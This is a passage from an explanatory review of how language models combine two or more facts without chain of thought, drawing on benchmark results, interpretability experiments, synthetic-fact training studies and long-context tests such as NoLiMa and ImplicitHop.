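| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Few of the errors are due to missing knowledge. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4 on this test, but it got 99.7% of the single facts right and, with chain of thought, answered 96.8% of the full questions correctly.

Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by a little over two-fifths from two-hop to three-hop questions. Another drop of the same proportion would leave about 19% on four-hop questions, but every model scored at or near chance on those. The comparison is rough because the longer questions use different facts, but the results look more like a limit on the number of steps than a steady loss at each step.

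Gemini 3 Pro's scores are less certain than the others because users cannot turn its reasoning off. To limit reasoning, the test supplied the start of the answer and marked any reply that contained reasoning as wrong. The model may still have done some hidden reasoning, although its failure on four-hop questions suggests that it did little.

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks, again without chain of thought. For each model, they estimated how long people need for questions that the model gets right half the time. That time has doubled roughly every year since 2019 for frontier models, reaching about three minutes with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* then put OpenAI's next major model at probably 15 to 40 minutes on the same tasks, far above the trend.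 Chains of lookups were among the tasks on which GPT-6 Astra scored much higher.

Subramani tried 24 handwritten prompts on GPT-6 Astra and on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Four of the prompts are versions of the same question, each with one more step than the last. In the shortest, the model has to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The second describes Belgrade as the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube, the third also describes the Danube as the longest river through Ulm, and the fourth also describes Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace.

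| Starting point | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from asking one question 20 or 50 times, so it measures how reliably the model answers that question, but not how well it would answer others of the same length. Still, Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts. When some of the facts are fairly rare, Subramani estimates Astra's limit at around four or five hops and Sol's at two or three.

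### The order of the lookups inside the network

Why should joining two known facts be hard at all? A likely answer lies in how a language model is built. It processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every word. (Strictly, it does this for every token, which may be only part of a word.) A layer can draw on the states of earlier words, but until the model has produced a word, information only moves up the stack. For the prompt "The empire ruled by Suleiman ended in the year", the two lookups would run as follows:

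1. In the early layers, the hidden state at "Suleiman" comes to represent the Ottoman Empire.
2. In the middle layers, that information passes to the last word, "year", where the model has to produce its answer.
3. In the later layers, the state at "year" changes from representing the empire to representing 1922.

The third step works only if the remaining layers can look up the date. If the model identifies the empire in too late a layer, or if only the early layers hold the date, it fails. It could still answer "When did the Ottoman Empire end?", because the empire's name is in the question and enters at the first layer. Chain of thought helps for the same reason. Once the model has written "Ottoman Empire", the name goes through all the layers.

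Yang and colleagues tested three sizes of LLaMA 2, Meta's 2023 model, for the two lookups, using 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". For the first hop, they changed the song from "Thriller" to "Superstition" and checked whether the hidden state at the end of the description moved toward Stevie Wonder's name. They measured this by feeding the state from a given layer directly into the model's output step and reading the probability of the name's first token. Because the title alone might raise that probability, they also kept the song and changed the relation from "a plagiarist of" to "the singer of".

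To test the second hop, they nudged the hidden state in the direction that most increased the probability of Stevie Wonder's name. If the model uses the singer's identity to find the mother, its predictions should then become more like those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The table gives the share of prompts whose predictions changed as expected, at whichever layer this happened most often, and chance is 50%.

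| Test | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, song changed | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, relation changed | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Only the first hop improved with size, which fits the finding that larger models did not have a smaller compositionality gap. The evidence for the second hop is modest, because the test counts any change in the right direction, however small. These results are averages, and they varied widely between types of question. For prompts about the president of the country with a certain national anthem, both hops showed the expected change more than 80% of the time at every size.

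Biran and colleagues asked when each lookup happens. They copied the hidden state at "Imagine" from one layer into a separate prompt that makes the model describe what the state represents, and checked whether the description mentioned John Lennon. They did the same with the hidden state at the last word, checking for Yoko Ono. In the LLaMA 2 model with 40 layers, when the final answer was right, Lennon first became readable at layer 8 on average and Ono at layer 17. The order was the same in all six models they tested.

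They also examined the questions that make up the compositionality gap, those a model got wrong although it knew both parts. The bridge entity was readable in 41% to 78% of these cases, depending on the model, so many of the failures came after the first hop had succeeded. If the models failed because they resolved the bridge too late, it should have appeared at a higher layer than in the successes. It did in four of the six models, most clearly in LLaMA 3 8B (layer 11.9 versus 8.9), but appeared slightly earlier in the other two.

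A direct intervention gives better evidence. Biran and colleagues took a hidden state from a later layer, inserted it into an earlier one and let the model continue from there, so that the earlier layers could process it again. This "back-patching" corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers. These figures are upper bounds, because a question counted as corrected if any combination of source and target layer worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 such combinations, so some of the corrections may be due to chance.

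Scores from newer models also suggest that the order of lookups matters. Without chain of thought, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each correctly added uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death in 128 out of 128 attempts. On a set of similar sums, they scored 85.7% and 89.0%, but they scored 7.3% and 36.0% when asked for the element whose atomic number was the sum. Naming an element from its number is easy by itself, but the model must first add the two numbers, which it can look up in parallel.

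The number of layers is only one limit. Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 achieved their scores on the January dataset with prompts that ended in irrelevant filler, the numbers from 1 to 300. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop score fell from 60% to 46%, and Opus 4's fell from 31% to 17%. The filler may help by giving the model more places to attempt each lookup. It cannot lengthen a chain of lookups in an ordinary model, because it passes through the same layers as everything else.

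### Why the later layers may lack the second fact

Back-patching suggests that later layers sometimes cannot retrieve a fact that earlier layers can. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, propose a reason. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, from scratch on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities, so that they knew exactly what it had seen. It learned every fact singly. It also saw 273,600 two-hop combinations, but none of them included any of the 2,000 facts that the researchers had set aside. They then tested it on new combinations:

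| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in combinations | Seen in combinations | Perfect | 100% |
| Seen only singly | Seen in combinations | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Seen in combinations | Seen only singly | Near chance | 97% |
| Seen only singly | Seen only singly | Near chance | 84% |

The ordinary network could use a fact as the second hop only if it had been trained on combinations that included that fact. Zhang and colleagues argue that when a fact appears alone in training, the lower layers already find the answer and the upper layers only pass it to the output. The upper layers therefore never learn to look that fact up. In support of this, a linear formula predicted the final hidden state from the fifth of the eight layers almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions.

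The looped network in the last column runs the same four layers twice, feeding the output of the first pass into the second. The layers that learned a fact can then also perform the second lookup. This is similar to back-patching, but it is part of the network from the start. The gain was smaller on sentences built from real facts in Wikidata. Looped networks got 62% to 79% of the questions right when the second fact had appeared only on its own.

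Unlike this small network, a large language model is trained on well-known facts many times and in many combinations. If the explanation also applies to large models, the second hop should be hardest when it depends on a fact that rarely appears alongside others. A model can probably use the date of the Ottoman Empire's end in a second hop, but it may fail when the fact is the fate of a minor principality. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, studied the same question by teaching models invented facts.

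A loop might also explain GPT-6 Astra's results. Subramani describes the model as a looped transformer and suspects that it can handle longer chains because it repeatedly accesses the early layers, where it can retrieve more facts. Subramani also reports that OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater general intelligence, not recurrence. In September 2026, Raschka still referred to "architecture rumors". Outside researchers don't have access to the model's layers, so they cannot repeat the hidden-state experiments on Astra to find out which explanation is right.

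## Experiments that control where each fact is stored

A wrong answer to Question B doesn't always show whether the model misread the museum guide, lacked a date or failed to connect the two. To separate these causes, researchers vary whether each fact is in the prompt (all the text the model receives), in the weights or in both.

It is hard to make sure that a fact is stored where the tester wants it. Researchers invent the facts that the model must not already know. To ensure that a fact is in the weights, they ask the model about it separately or train the model on it.

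### A pronoun that takes two facts to resolve

*The KITMUS Test* (Arodi, Pömsl and colleagues, 2022) asked models to work out whom a pronoun refers to. In one item, Mujica works as a model, Rosenow is an architect, and the two meet at a bus station. One of them, referred to only as "he", then talks about a career designing buildings and houses. To pick Rosenow, a reader needs one fact about a person (Rosenow is an architect) and one about the world (architects design buildings).

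The passage always states the first fact, because the characters are invented and no model could know their jobs. The second fact has three possible placements:

| Where the fact about the world is | What the passage contains |
|---|---|
| Weights only | Real jobs, with no explanation of what they involve |
| Weights and passage | Real jobs with an explanation, such as that a politician seeks an elected seat in government |
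| Passage only | Invented jobs or job descriptions, such as that the work of a "mirituer" is "ehemting smorbtly" |

Six people answered a sample of 96 items. They got more than 90% right with the full passage but less than 10% right without the sentences about jobs, mostly because they said the questions were unanswerable. The bus station scene alone therefore does not reveal the answer.

The models were pronoun-resolution programs from before 2021. The strongest, BERT4Coref, had been trained on OntoNotes, a standard collection of annotated text. When the second fact was only in its weights, it chose the correct character in 43% of items with two characters and 14% of items with four. Random guessing would score 50% and 25%, but the model can score lower because it may link the pronoun to something other than a character. After training on 2,000 KITMUS examples, it scored 99% and 94%. The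 test used none of the names, jobs or sentence patterns from those examples, so the training could not have supplied the missing facts and must have taught the model to use facts already in its weights.

A separate check supports this. When asked which job matched a description, BERT, the network inside BERT4Coref, ranked the right job first for 90% of the jobs tested. ELMo, an older network, did so for 45%. C2F, the pronoun program built on ELMo, reached 48% on the four-character items after the same training. Neither program did consistently better on descriptions that share a word root with the job, as in "firefighters put out fires".

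With four characters, BERT4Coref's accuracy after training depended heavily on where the second fact was:

| Placement of the fact about the world | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weights only | 94% |
| Weights and passage | 96% |
| Passage only, real job with a new description in ordinary words | 48% |
| Passage only, invented job with a real description | 43% |
| Passage only, invented job with a description in invented words | 26% |

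The last result seems odd because those items can be solved by matching words. If the passage says that a remaller's work is "socring clatodemnly" and that "she" has made a career of socring clatodemnly, then she is the remaller. Arodi and colleagues suggest that BERT breaks unfamiliar words into fragments that have no meaning for the model. Memory was a more reliable source than the passage for BERT, while later language models show the opposite.

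### Training a model on invented facts

For *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans put both facts into the weights themselves. They invented 693 triplets, each consisting of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is in which city Russ's spouse was born. They then divided the triplets into two groups:

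- For 450 triplets, the training data included the single facts and the two-hop questions, with answers both with and without chain of thought. These were meant to teach the skill of combining facts.
- For the other 243, the training data included only the single facts. The two-hop questions about these were the test.

Wording every question 30 ways gave 68,580 question-answer pairs. Because the people and their connections are made up, a model can't have seen an answer before or learned to associate Russ with Showing.

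All four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, learned the single facts. They did well on the test questions when they could write out their reasoning (chain of thought), but scored at chance when they could not. Without chain of thought, the two open-weight models gave the correct city about the same probability, as measured by loss, as a city taken from another question.

The researchers tried to repair this in Llama 3 8B in two ways. One was to control which layers stored each fact, in case the model had stored the second fact too early in the network to use it. They trained the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, then trained all the layers on the two-hop questions. The loss fell slightly but stayed near chance. They had some reason to expect this, because facts stored in random layers would be in the right order for about half of the pairs. If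 order were the only problem, accuracy should have been near 50% without the repair.

The other attempt rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity. When the model read "Russ's spouse", the training pushed the hidden state in layer 10 toward Hay's name. This worked for the training triplets but not for new ones. The researchers acknowledge that even if it had worked for new triplets, the reward would not have trained later layers to use the name to look up a city.

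Models did better when the two facts were closer together. When each training document contained both facts of a triplet, Llama 3 8B answered some of the two-hop questions correctly without chain of thought. This is weak evidence of inference, because "Russ" and "Showing" occur in the same text and the model can learn to link them directly, without Hay. The model also had some success without this training, when the prompt listed the two facts among those of ten other triplets in random order.

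The best evidence comes from a mixed case, in which one fact was invented and the other real. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on 17 small sets of facts that connect invented people to real things. For example, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala. They then asked who created her favorite language. The model had to know from its original training that Martin Odersky created Scala. These are the average results:

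| Question | Accuracy without chain of thought |
|---|---|
| Invented first fact | Over 99% |
| Real second fact | About 65% |
| Both together | About 20% |

Nobody had written about Nadia before, so no text could have linked her to Odersky, and the model must sometimes have combined the two facts internally. It knew the second fact about 65% of the time, so it succeeded in only roughly three in ten (20/65) of the cases where it could have, a compositionality gap of about 70%. The estimate is rough because it pools 63 kinds of question, and a few of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

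The researchers suspect that a model represents a name differently when it has to produce the name and when it has to look something up under it. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the first use of "Hay", and training on Hay's birthplace teaches the second, but nothing connects the two uses. They cannot fully explain why the mixed case, with one real fact, succeeds. One plausible explanation is that Scala appears in a great many documents and in many roles, whereas Hay appears in only two facts. This would fit the results from the small network that Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained, which could use a fact as a second hop only if it had been trained on combinations that included that fact.

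An experiment with invented biographies supports this. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models recalled about 97% of single facts but answered only about 1% of two-hop questions, such as when someone's friend was born. The researchers then added two-hop statements about some of the people, such as one that gives the birthday of a person's friend without naming the friend. Accuracy on new questions about those people rose to as much as 76%, but it stayed at 1% to 2% for everyone else, whichever of nine formats the statements took. Statements that named the friend helped only if the data also included some that didn't.

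Balesni, Korbak and Evans saw the same pattern when practice on 450 triplets did not improve performance on the other 243. In both experiments, the models seem to have learned something about particular people rather than a general method of combining facts. Most of the models Karmim and colleagues trained have 124 million parameters and the largest has 774 million, so a far larger model with more varied training might learn the general method.

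### The same chain in the prompt, in memory or in both

Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, compared the two stores directly in 15 open models with reasoning off. They took chains of one to six real facts from Wikidata. "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" is a two-hop example. They kept 200 chains of each length and excluded those with an obvious shortcut, such as a direct link in Wikidata between two entities that are not neighbors in the chain. Each model then met the chains under three conditions:

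1. **Memory only.** The model gets the question without any facts. A chain counts only if the model can answer a separate question about each fact in it.
2. **Prompt only.** The prompt states every fact, but with invented names, so the model's memory is of no use.
3. **Both.** The prompt states every fact with the real names, and the model may also remember them.

In the second and third conditions, the prompt also contains 16 decoy chains with the same relations. Without them, a prompt about *Jaws* would contain only one year of birth, and a model could simply return it, as it could with HotpotQA's question about the bonobo. With 17 chains, a model that picks one of the final answers at random is right about 6% of the time.

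Detailed results cover three models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families. At two hops, all three answered 100% of the questions from the prompt but 37% to 64% from memory. At six hops, they answered 4% to 29% from the prompt, 2% to 6% from memory, and 36% to 71% with both. With only the prompt, Kimi declined the least of the three, from 99% at three hops to 81% at four, 58% at five and 29% at six.

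The models had learned every fact in the memory condition, so missing knowledge doesn't explain why they did worse there. A likelier reason is that a model can access facts in the prompt at any layer, but may be able to retrieve stored facts only at some layers. Balesni, Korbak and Evans give a similar explanation for why their own models succeeded when the facts were in the prompt.

The reason having both sources helped so much at six hops is less clear. The models may have relied on memory when they failed to follow the text. But the names also changed between the two conditions, and familiar names might help even when a model doesn't need to recall anything. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the names, dates and numbers in 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles with invented ones, while keeping each text consistent so that, for example, totals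 still added up. Accuracy fell by up to 15.7 points. The models' wrong answers on the invented versions were rarely the correct answers for the real ones, so reciting memorised answers was not the main cause of the drop.

Familiar names do not always help, though. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 7 points lower on MemoReason's reasoning questions when the details were invented, but the larger gpt-oss-120b did better with invented names in SynthWorlds.

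Real names also make some decoys easy to rule out. A model that knows roughly when *Jaws* came out can reject a director born in 1650. The prompt-only condition uses invented film titles, which don't indicate when a film came out. A model could therefore do better in the combined condition by using background knowledge to eliminate answers, without following the whole chain.

*Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an experiment that kept the names constant and converted documents into extra weights for the model. On 300 questions from HotpotQA and 300 from a similar dataset, models did worse with these weights alone than with the text, because the conversion lost details. They did better with both the weights and the text than with the text alone. Storing a fact in the weights as well as the prompt can therefore help, even when its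 wording doesn't change.

Putting facts in the prompt also has an advantage when the facts come from news. For *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 10,000 four-option questions about events of 2024 and gave them to three older models with about 7 billion parameters each.

| How the models got the new facts | Accuracy |
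|---|---|
| Not at all | 28–33% |
| Further training on the articles | 32–39% |
| A search that put relevant passages in the prompt | 65–75% |
| Training on questions and answers | 81–88% |

The highest scores are hard to compare with the rest. The training and test questions came from the same articles, so some training answers may have revealed test answers. The models could also have learned what a correct option tends to look like.

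The second row has a different problem, which is that the researchers did not check whether the models could recall the individual facts after reading the articles. The facts may never have been stored in the weights in a usable form, and the table can't distinguish that from a failure to combine them. ImplicitHop avoids this ambiguity by testing every fact on its own.

### Why smaller models fail with every fact in front of them

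Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that two-hop questions can be hard even when the text states both facts, whereas a score of 100% suggests that they are easy. The 64 models in that work have 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and were trained on one to two trillion tokens of web text. The test has seven sentences. Three give people's birth years, three say that someone else was born in the same year as one of those people, and the last asks for the birth year of someone in the second group.

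Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%. The 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50%, and every other type of model stayed within five points of guessing. When Allen-Zhu mixed 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text into the test, even the best models lost most of their advantage. All the models scored at least 99% when a short text stated the year of birth directly, so the low scores were not caused by difficulty reading a single fact.

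Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found a similar weakness in Llama 2 7B. For instance, they told the model that a species belongs to a genus and that the genus belongs to a family, with made-up names for all three, and asked it to name the species' family. The model could do this when the prompt contained only one such chain. Adding a second chain about another species halved the probability of the right answer, as if the model were choosing between the two families at random.

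To see what was going wrong, they trained a three-layer network on similar puzzles. At first it also guessed among the possible endings. Then, quite suddenly, it began to answer almost perfectly, using one layer for each step:

1. In the first layer, each name picks up the name it depends on, so the genus carries a note of its species and the family a note of its genus.
2. In the second layer, the species in the question finds the genus that carries its name.
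3. In the third layer, that genus finds the family that carries its name.

Llama 2 initially seemed to be in the guessing stage, but training it on just 1,000 prompts with one distracting chain each was enough to move it past that stage. It then gave the right answer a high probability even when the prompt contained five chains.

This points to the most likely reason for the conflict with ImplicitHop. Allen-Zhu and Guo et al. tested base models, which have been trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. The models with perfect two-hop scores in ImplicitHop are recent and were probably trained on many questions about a prompt. The Llama 3 8B that could sometimes combine two facts from a list had also been trained beyond the base stage. However, the models in ImplicitHop with published two-hop scores on these chains are also much larger, and none of these studies separates the effect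 of size from that of later training.

The evidence is mixed on when to train a model on two-hop examples. Allen-Zhu recommends including them early in the original training, because experiments on other skills suggest that brief training afterwards comes too late. Llama 2's rapid improvement is evidence against this, at least for a narrow task. But Guo and colleagues tested the model on the same kind of prompt it was trained on, so it may not have learned to combine facts in general.

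The form of the question also affects accuracy. In one ImplicitHop test, the prompt lists the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron correctly named a direct neighbor of a given point 99% to 100% of the time. They correctly named a point exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time, while a random choice would be right roughly 14% of the time.

These same models scored 100% on two-hop chains, but chains are an easy kind of inference. Each step in a chain has a named relation and exactly one continuation, while each point in the network has about three neighbors, and a model must also reject points it could reach in a single step. This difference in difficulty can't explain why the base models failed, however, since Allen-Zhu's question is also a simple chain.

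### One fact in the text and the next in memory

None of the ImplicitHop conditions reproduces Question B. In the combined condition, each fact is in the prompt and may also be in memory, so a model could rely on either source for the entire chain. The Nadia and Scala example combines a new fact with an old one, but both are in the weights by the time the model sees the question.

KITMUS splits the facts between the passage and the weights when it leaves real jobs unexplained. The model can learn that Rosenow is an architect only from the passage, and it has to rely on its weights for what architects do. But the task is closer to Question A than to Question B, because the answer is always a name in the passage and the model only has to choose between candidates. An ImplicitHop prompt would match Question B more closely if it named a real person as the director of an invented film and included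 decoys for other films. The model would have to find the director in the text and recall their year of birth.

*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) uses a similar design with yes-or-no questions. A prompt might say that excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables, and then ask whether excessive rain improves Timmy's health. The model has to get the link between rain and vegetables from the prompt and the link between vegetables and health from memory. GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored between 60% and 75%, where guessing would score 50%. When the prompt repeated something the models already knew, such as that heavy rain causes floods, they scored 90% or more.

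GPT-5 wrote out its reasoning, so it could probably work out that vegetables are healthy. It may have rejected the odd premise or taken the question to be about rain in general. The researchers suggest that the models expect rain not to make children eat vegetables, which would make this a mild form of knowledge conflict. Training GPT-4o on just 160 examples raised its score to about 90%. Those examples were enough to show it what kind of answer the test required, but too few to teach it much about the world.

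The facts can also be split the other way, with the first hop in memory and the second in the text. Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025), in *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, did this by deleting the document for the first hop from MuSiQue questions. In a question like the one about the currency used where Billy Giles died, the model would no longer be able to read that he died in Belfast. They also asked the model for the missing fact on its own, which let them separate the questions where it knew the fact from those where it did not. These are the results of Qwen2.5 7B, an Alibaba model from 2024, on two-hop questions before and after the deletion:

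| Version of the model | Missing fact known | Missing fact not known |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 33.6% → 33.3% | 26.0% → 20.8% |
| Chain of thought | 40.2% → 30.0% | 40.3% → 14.8% |
| Trained on MuSiQue | 57.5% → 52.2% | 63.9% → 36.2% |

Removing the document lowered accuracy much less when the model already knew the fact it contained. With chain of thought, accuracy fell by 10 points when the model had shown that it knew the fact and by more than 25 when it had not. At least some of the time, then, the model was recalling the missing fact and continuing with the text. But the 10-point drop shows that memory did not fully replace the document.

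The right-hand column also shows how many questions a model can answer when the first fact is in neither the documents nor its memory. The version trained on MuSiQue still got 36.2% of them right, probably because only one of the remaining documents offered an answer of the right type. On four-hop questions, deleting the document barely changed that version's accuracy even when the missing fact was not in its memory (56.2% before and 57.2% after), so those scores are little help in judging whether it combined text with memory.

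## Finding evidence in long texts when no words match

In a long text, a reader needs background knowledge to find the evidence as well as to interpret it. If the museum guide ran to 300 pages, a reader with Question A could look up "empire" and "1900" in the index and never reach the page on Suleiman, which contains neither term. They would have to read through the guide until they came to Suleiman's coins, and recognise that his empire lasted into the 20th century.

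Early tests of how well models read long texts avoided this difficulty. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the tester hides one sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks about it in nearly the same words. The model can find the needle through a literal match, which is a word that appears in both the question and the relevant part of the text.

### A needle that shares no words with the question

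NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark, removes almost all literal matches between its questions and its needles, the sentences hidden in a long text that hold the answers. One needle says that a character called Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House. One question asks which character has been to Dresden, and a harder one asks which character has been to Saxony.

| Fact | Needed for | Status |
|---|---|---|
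| Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House | Both questions | Stated |
| The Semper Opera House is in Dresden | Both questions | Unstated |
| Dresden is in Saxony | Saxony only | Unstated |

NoLiMa counts only the unstated facts as hops, so the Dresden question has one hop and the Saxony question has two. (The reader must also assume that people have been to the city they live in.)

NoLiMa has 58 pairs of a question and a needle. Its haystacks consist of short book extracts joined in random order. They exclude passages that might support a different answer and words close in meaning to the questions' key words. Each needle is placed in five haystacks at 26 positions, which makes 58 × 5 × 26 = 7,540 tests for every text length. About 7% of the words in a NoLiMa question also occur in the relevant text, compared with about 90% in the original needle test.

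A model that doesn't know where the Semper Opera House is would fail however short the text is. The designers therefore measured each model's base score on short texts. For each pair, they took the highest of the model's average scores at 250, 500 and 1,000 tokens, then averaged these values over all 58 pairs. A model's effective length is the longest text at which it reaches 85% of its base score.

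GPT-4o had a base score of 99.3%, so its threshold was 84.4%. It scored 89.2% at 8,000 tokens and 81.6% at 16,000, so its effective length was 8,000 tokens, although it accepts 128,000. At 32,000 tokens it scored 69.7%, which was one of the better results at the time, since 10 of the 12 models first tested fell below half their base score at that length.

### What helps a model find the needle

The designers ran further tests on Llama 3.3 70B. These are its scores at 32,000 tokens:

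| Question | Ordinary prompt | With chain of thought | With four names to choose from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the landmark itself | 98.5% | – | – |
| One hop | 56.2% | 60.6% | 93.1% |
| Two hops | 25.9% | 34.3% | 87.2% |

The top row shows that Llama could find and read the needle in a text of this length when the question mentioned the opera house. It had trouble only when it had to recognise the needle by its meaning.

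Chain of thought helped a little, and more on two-hop questions. It works well when the model has the evidence and must reason from it, but here the model first has to find the evidence. In principle, it could list Saxony's landmarks and look for each one. That is much harder than going from the opera house to Saxony, because the opera house is in one state but Saxony has thousands of places a needle could mention.

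Multiple choice helped far more. The options include Yuki's name, which also appears in the needle, so they restore a literal match. Guessing accounts for only part of the gain. If Llama had picked one of the four names at random whenever it would otherwise have failed, its two-hop score would have risen to about 44%, but it actually rose to 87.2%.

Literal matches can also mislead models. Adding an irrelevant sentence containing the question's key word, such as one about a newspaper article on Dresden, reduced GPT-4o's effective length from 8,000 tokens to 1,000.

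### Why longer texts make the search harder

The designers explain these results by the way a language model draws on earlier words, a mechanism called attention. At each word, the model computes a score for every earlier word. Softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the model takes in more information from words with higher weights. If the relevant word scores *s* points above each of *n* other words, its weight is

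weight = *e*^*s* / (*e*^*s* + *n*).

A shared word tends to produce a large lead and a mere association a smaller one. With invented leads of 10 and 6, the relevant word gets these weights:

| Type of link | Lead (*s*) | 1,000 other words | 32,000 other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared word | 10 | 96% | 41% |
| Association only | 6 | 29% | 1% |

A real model computes many sets of weights in every layer, so the example shows only the direction of the effect. On two-hop questions, the total length of the text mattered more than the needle's position in it, which fits this account.

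Models also did worse when the needle mentioned the landmark before the person. In "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", the name comes first, so the hidden state at "Opera House" can include it, and a model that finds the landmark also finds the person. If the needle instead says that the Semper Opera House is next to where Yuki lives, the landmark's hidden state cannot include the name, because the name comes later.

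Long inputs probably cause problems besides competition for attention. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put a problem's evidence at the start of the input, the question at the end and irrelevant tokens in between. Llama 3.1 8B could recite the evidence and question exactly for 970 of 1,000 exam questions padded to 30,000 tokens, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

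They then masked the irrelevant tokens, which gave them no weight. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy at adding up three numbers from a list fell from 97% to 47%. The masked tokens couldn't compete with the evidence, so the likely cause is the distance between the evidence and the question. In another test, they put the evidence right before the question and added blank space before both. This kept the distance constant, but accuracy still fell by up to 20 points, so competition and distance can't explain all the losses.

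Larger models' scores fell less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost at most 7 points on any of four tasks. The figures for Anthropic's Claude are doubtful, because the table gives identical numbers for two unrelated tasks.

A simple remedy is to have the model recite the evidence and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt. On school mathematics problems with 26,250 tokens of essays added, this raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, from 35.5% to 66.7%. It would help less on NoLiMa, where a model has to recognise the evidence before it can recite it.

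### Later scores on NoLiMa

Pal, Hovsepian and colleagues (2025), in *Tagging-Augmented Generation*, tested two Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 81.2% at 250 tokens to 32.7% at 32,000. The score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reasoned before answering, fell from 94.7% to 45.6%. Labelling parts of the text with categories raised that 45.6% to 52.4%, and defining the categories in the prompt without labelling the text raised it to 49.9%. But the categories came from the key words that NoLiMa's designers used to build the needles, so the labels revealed some of what the model was supposed to infer.

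Small models still do badly. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) gives scores for two models from Alibaba, with and without a change to how they handle the positions of words:

| Model | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, modified | 56.5% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.6% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, modified | 38.0% | 8.3% |

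The change helps without retraining the models on new facts, so some of the original failures did not come from missing knowledge. Both modified models still miss most needles at 32,000 tokens.

Evidence on stronger models comes mostly from other tasks. *Context Rot* (2025), a report by Chroma, which sells search software, found that 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. On *CorpusQA* (2026), which requires analysis across many documents, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.2% at 128,000 tokens and 50.7% at a million. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, 2026), models searched long lists for runs of words that meet a condition, such as being in alphabetical order. GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on several basic versions but much worse on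 harder ones. None of these tasks isolates the effect of removing shared words.

### Asking for the evidence as well as the answer

Because a model can name the right character by luck, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, numbered the lines of NoLiMa-style texts and asked models to cite the ones they used. One needle reads "Then Stuart mentioned that he has been vegan for years." The one-hop question is who cannot eat fish-based meals. The two-hop question is who cannot eat Brandade, so answering it also requires knowing that this dish contains fish. In other needles, a character is lactose intolerant, and the questions are about milk and cappuccino.

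They compared three conditions:

| Condition | What the text states |
|---|---|
| Single needle | The character's diet |
| Two needles | The character's diet, and that Brandade contains salted cod |
| Contradictory | The character's diet, and something false, such as that falafel contains minced lamb |

Each combination of text length and question type had only 16 single-needle cases, made by putting each of four needles at four positions. One case changes the score by 6.25 percentage points, and a score of 8 out of 16 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 72%. The real uncertainty is greater, because the cases reuse the same four sentences about two diets. The table gives the number of correct answers when models did not have to cite lines. A million characters is about 240,000 tokens.

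| Model | Hops | 10,000 characters | 100,000 characters | Longest text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 (1 million) |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 16 | 16 | 15 (1 million) |
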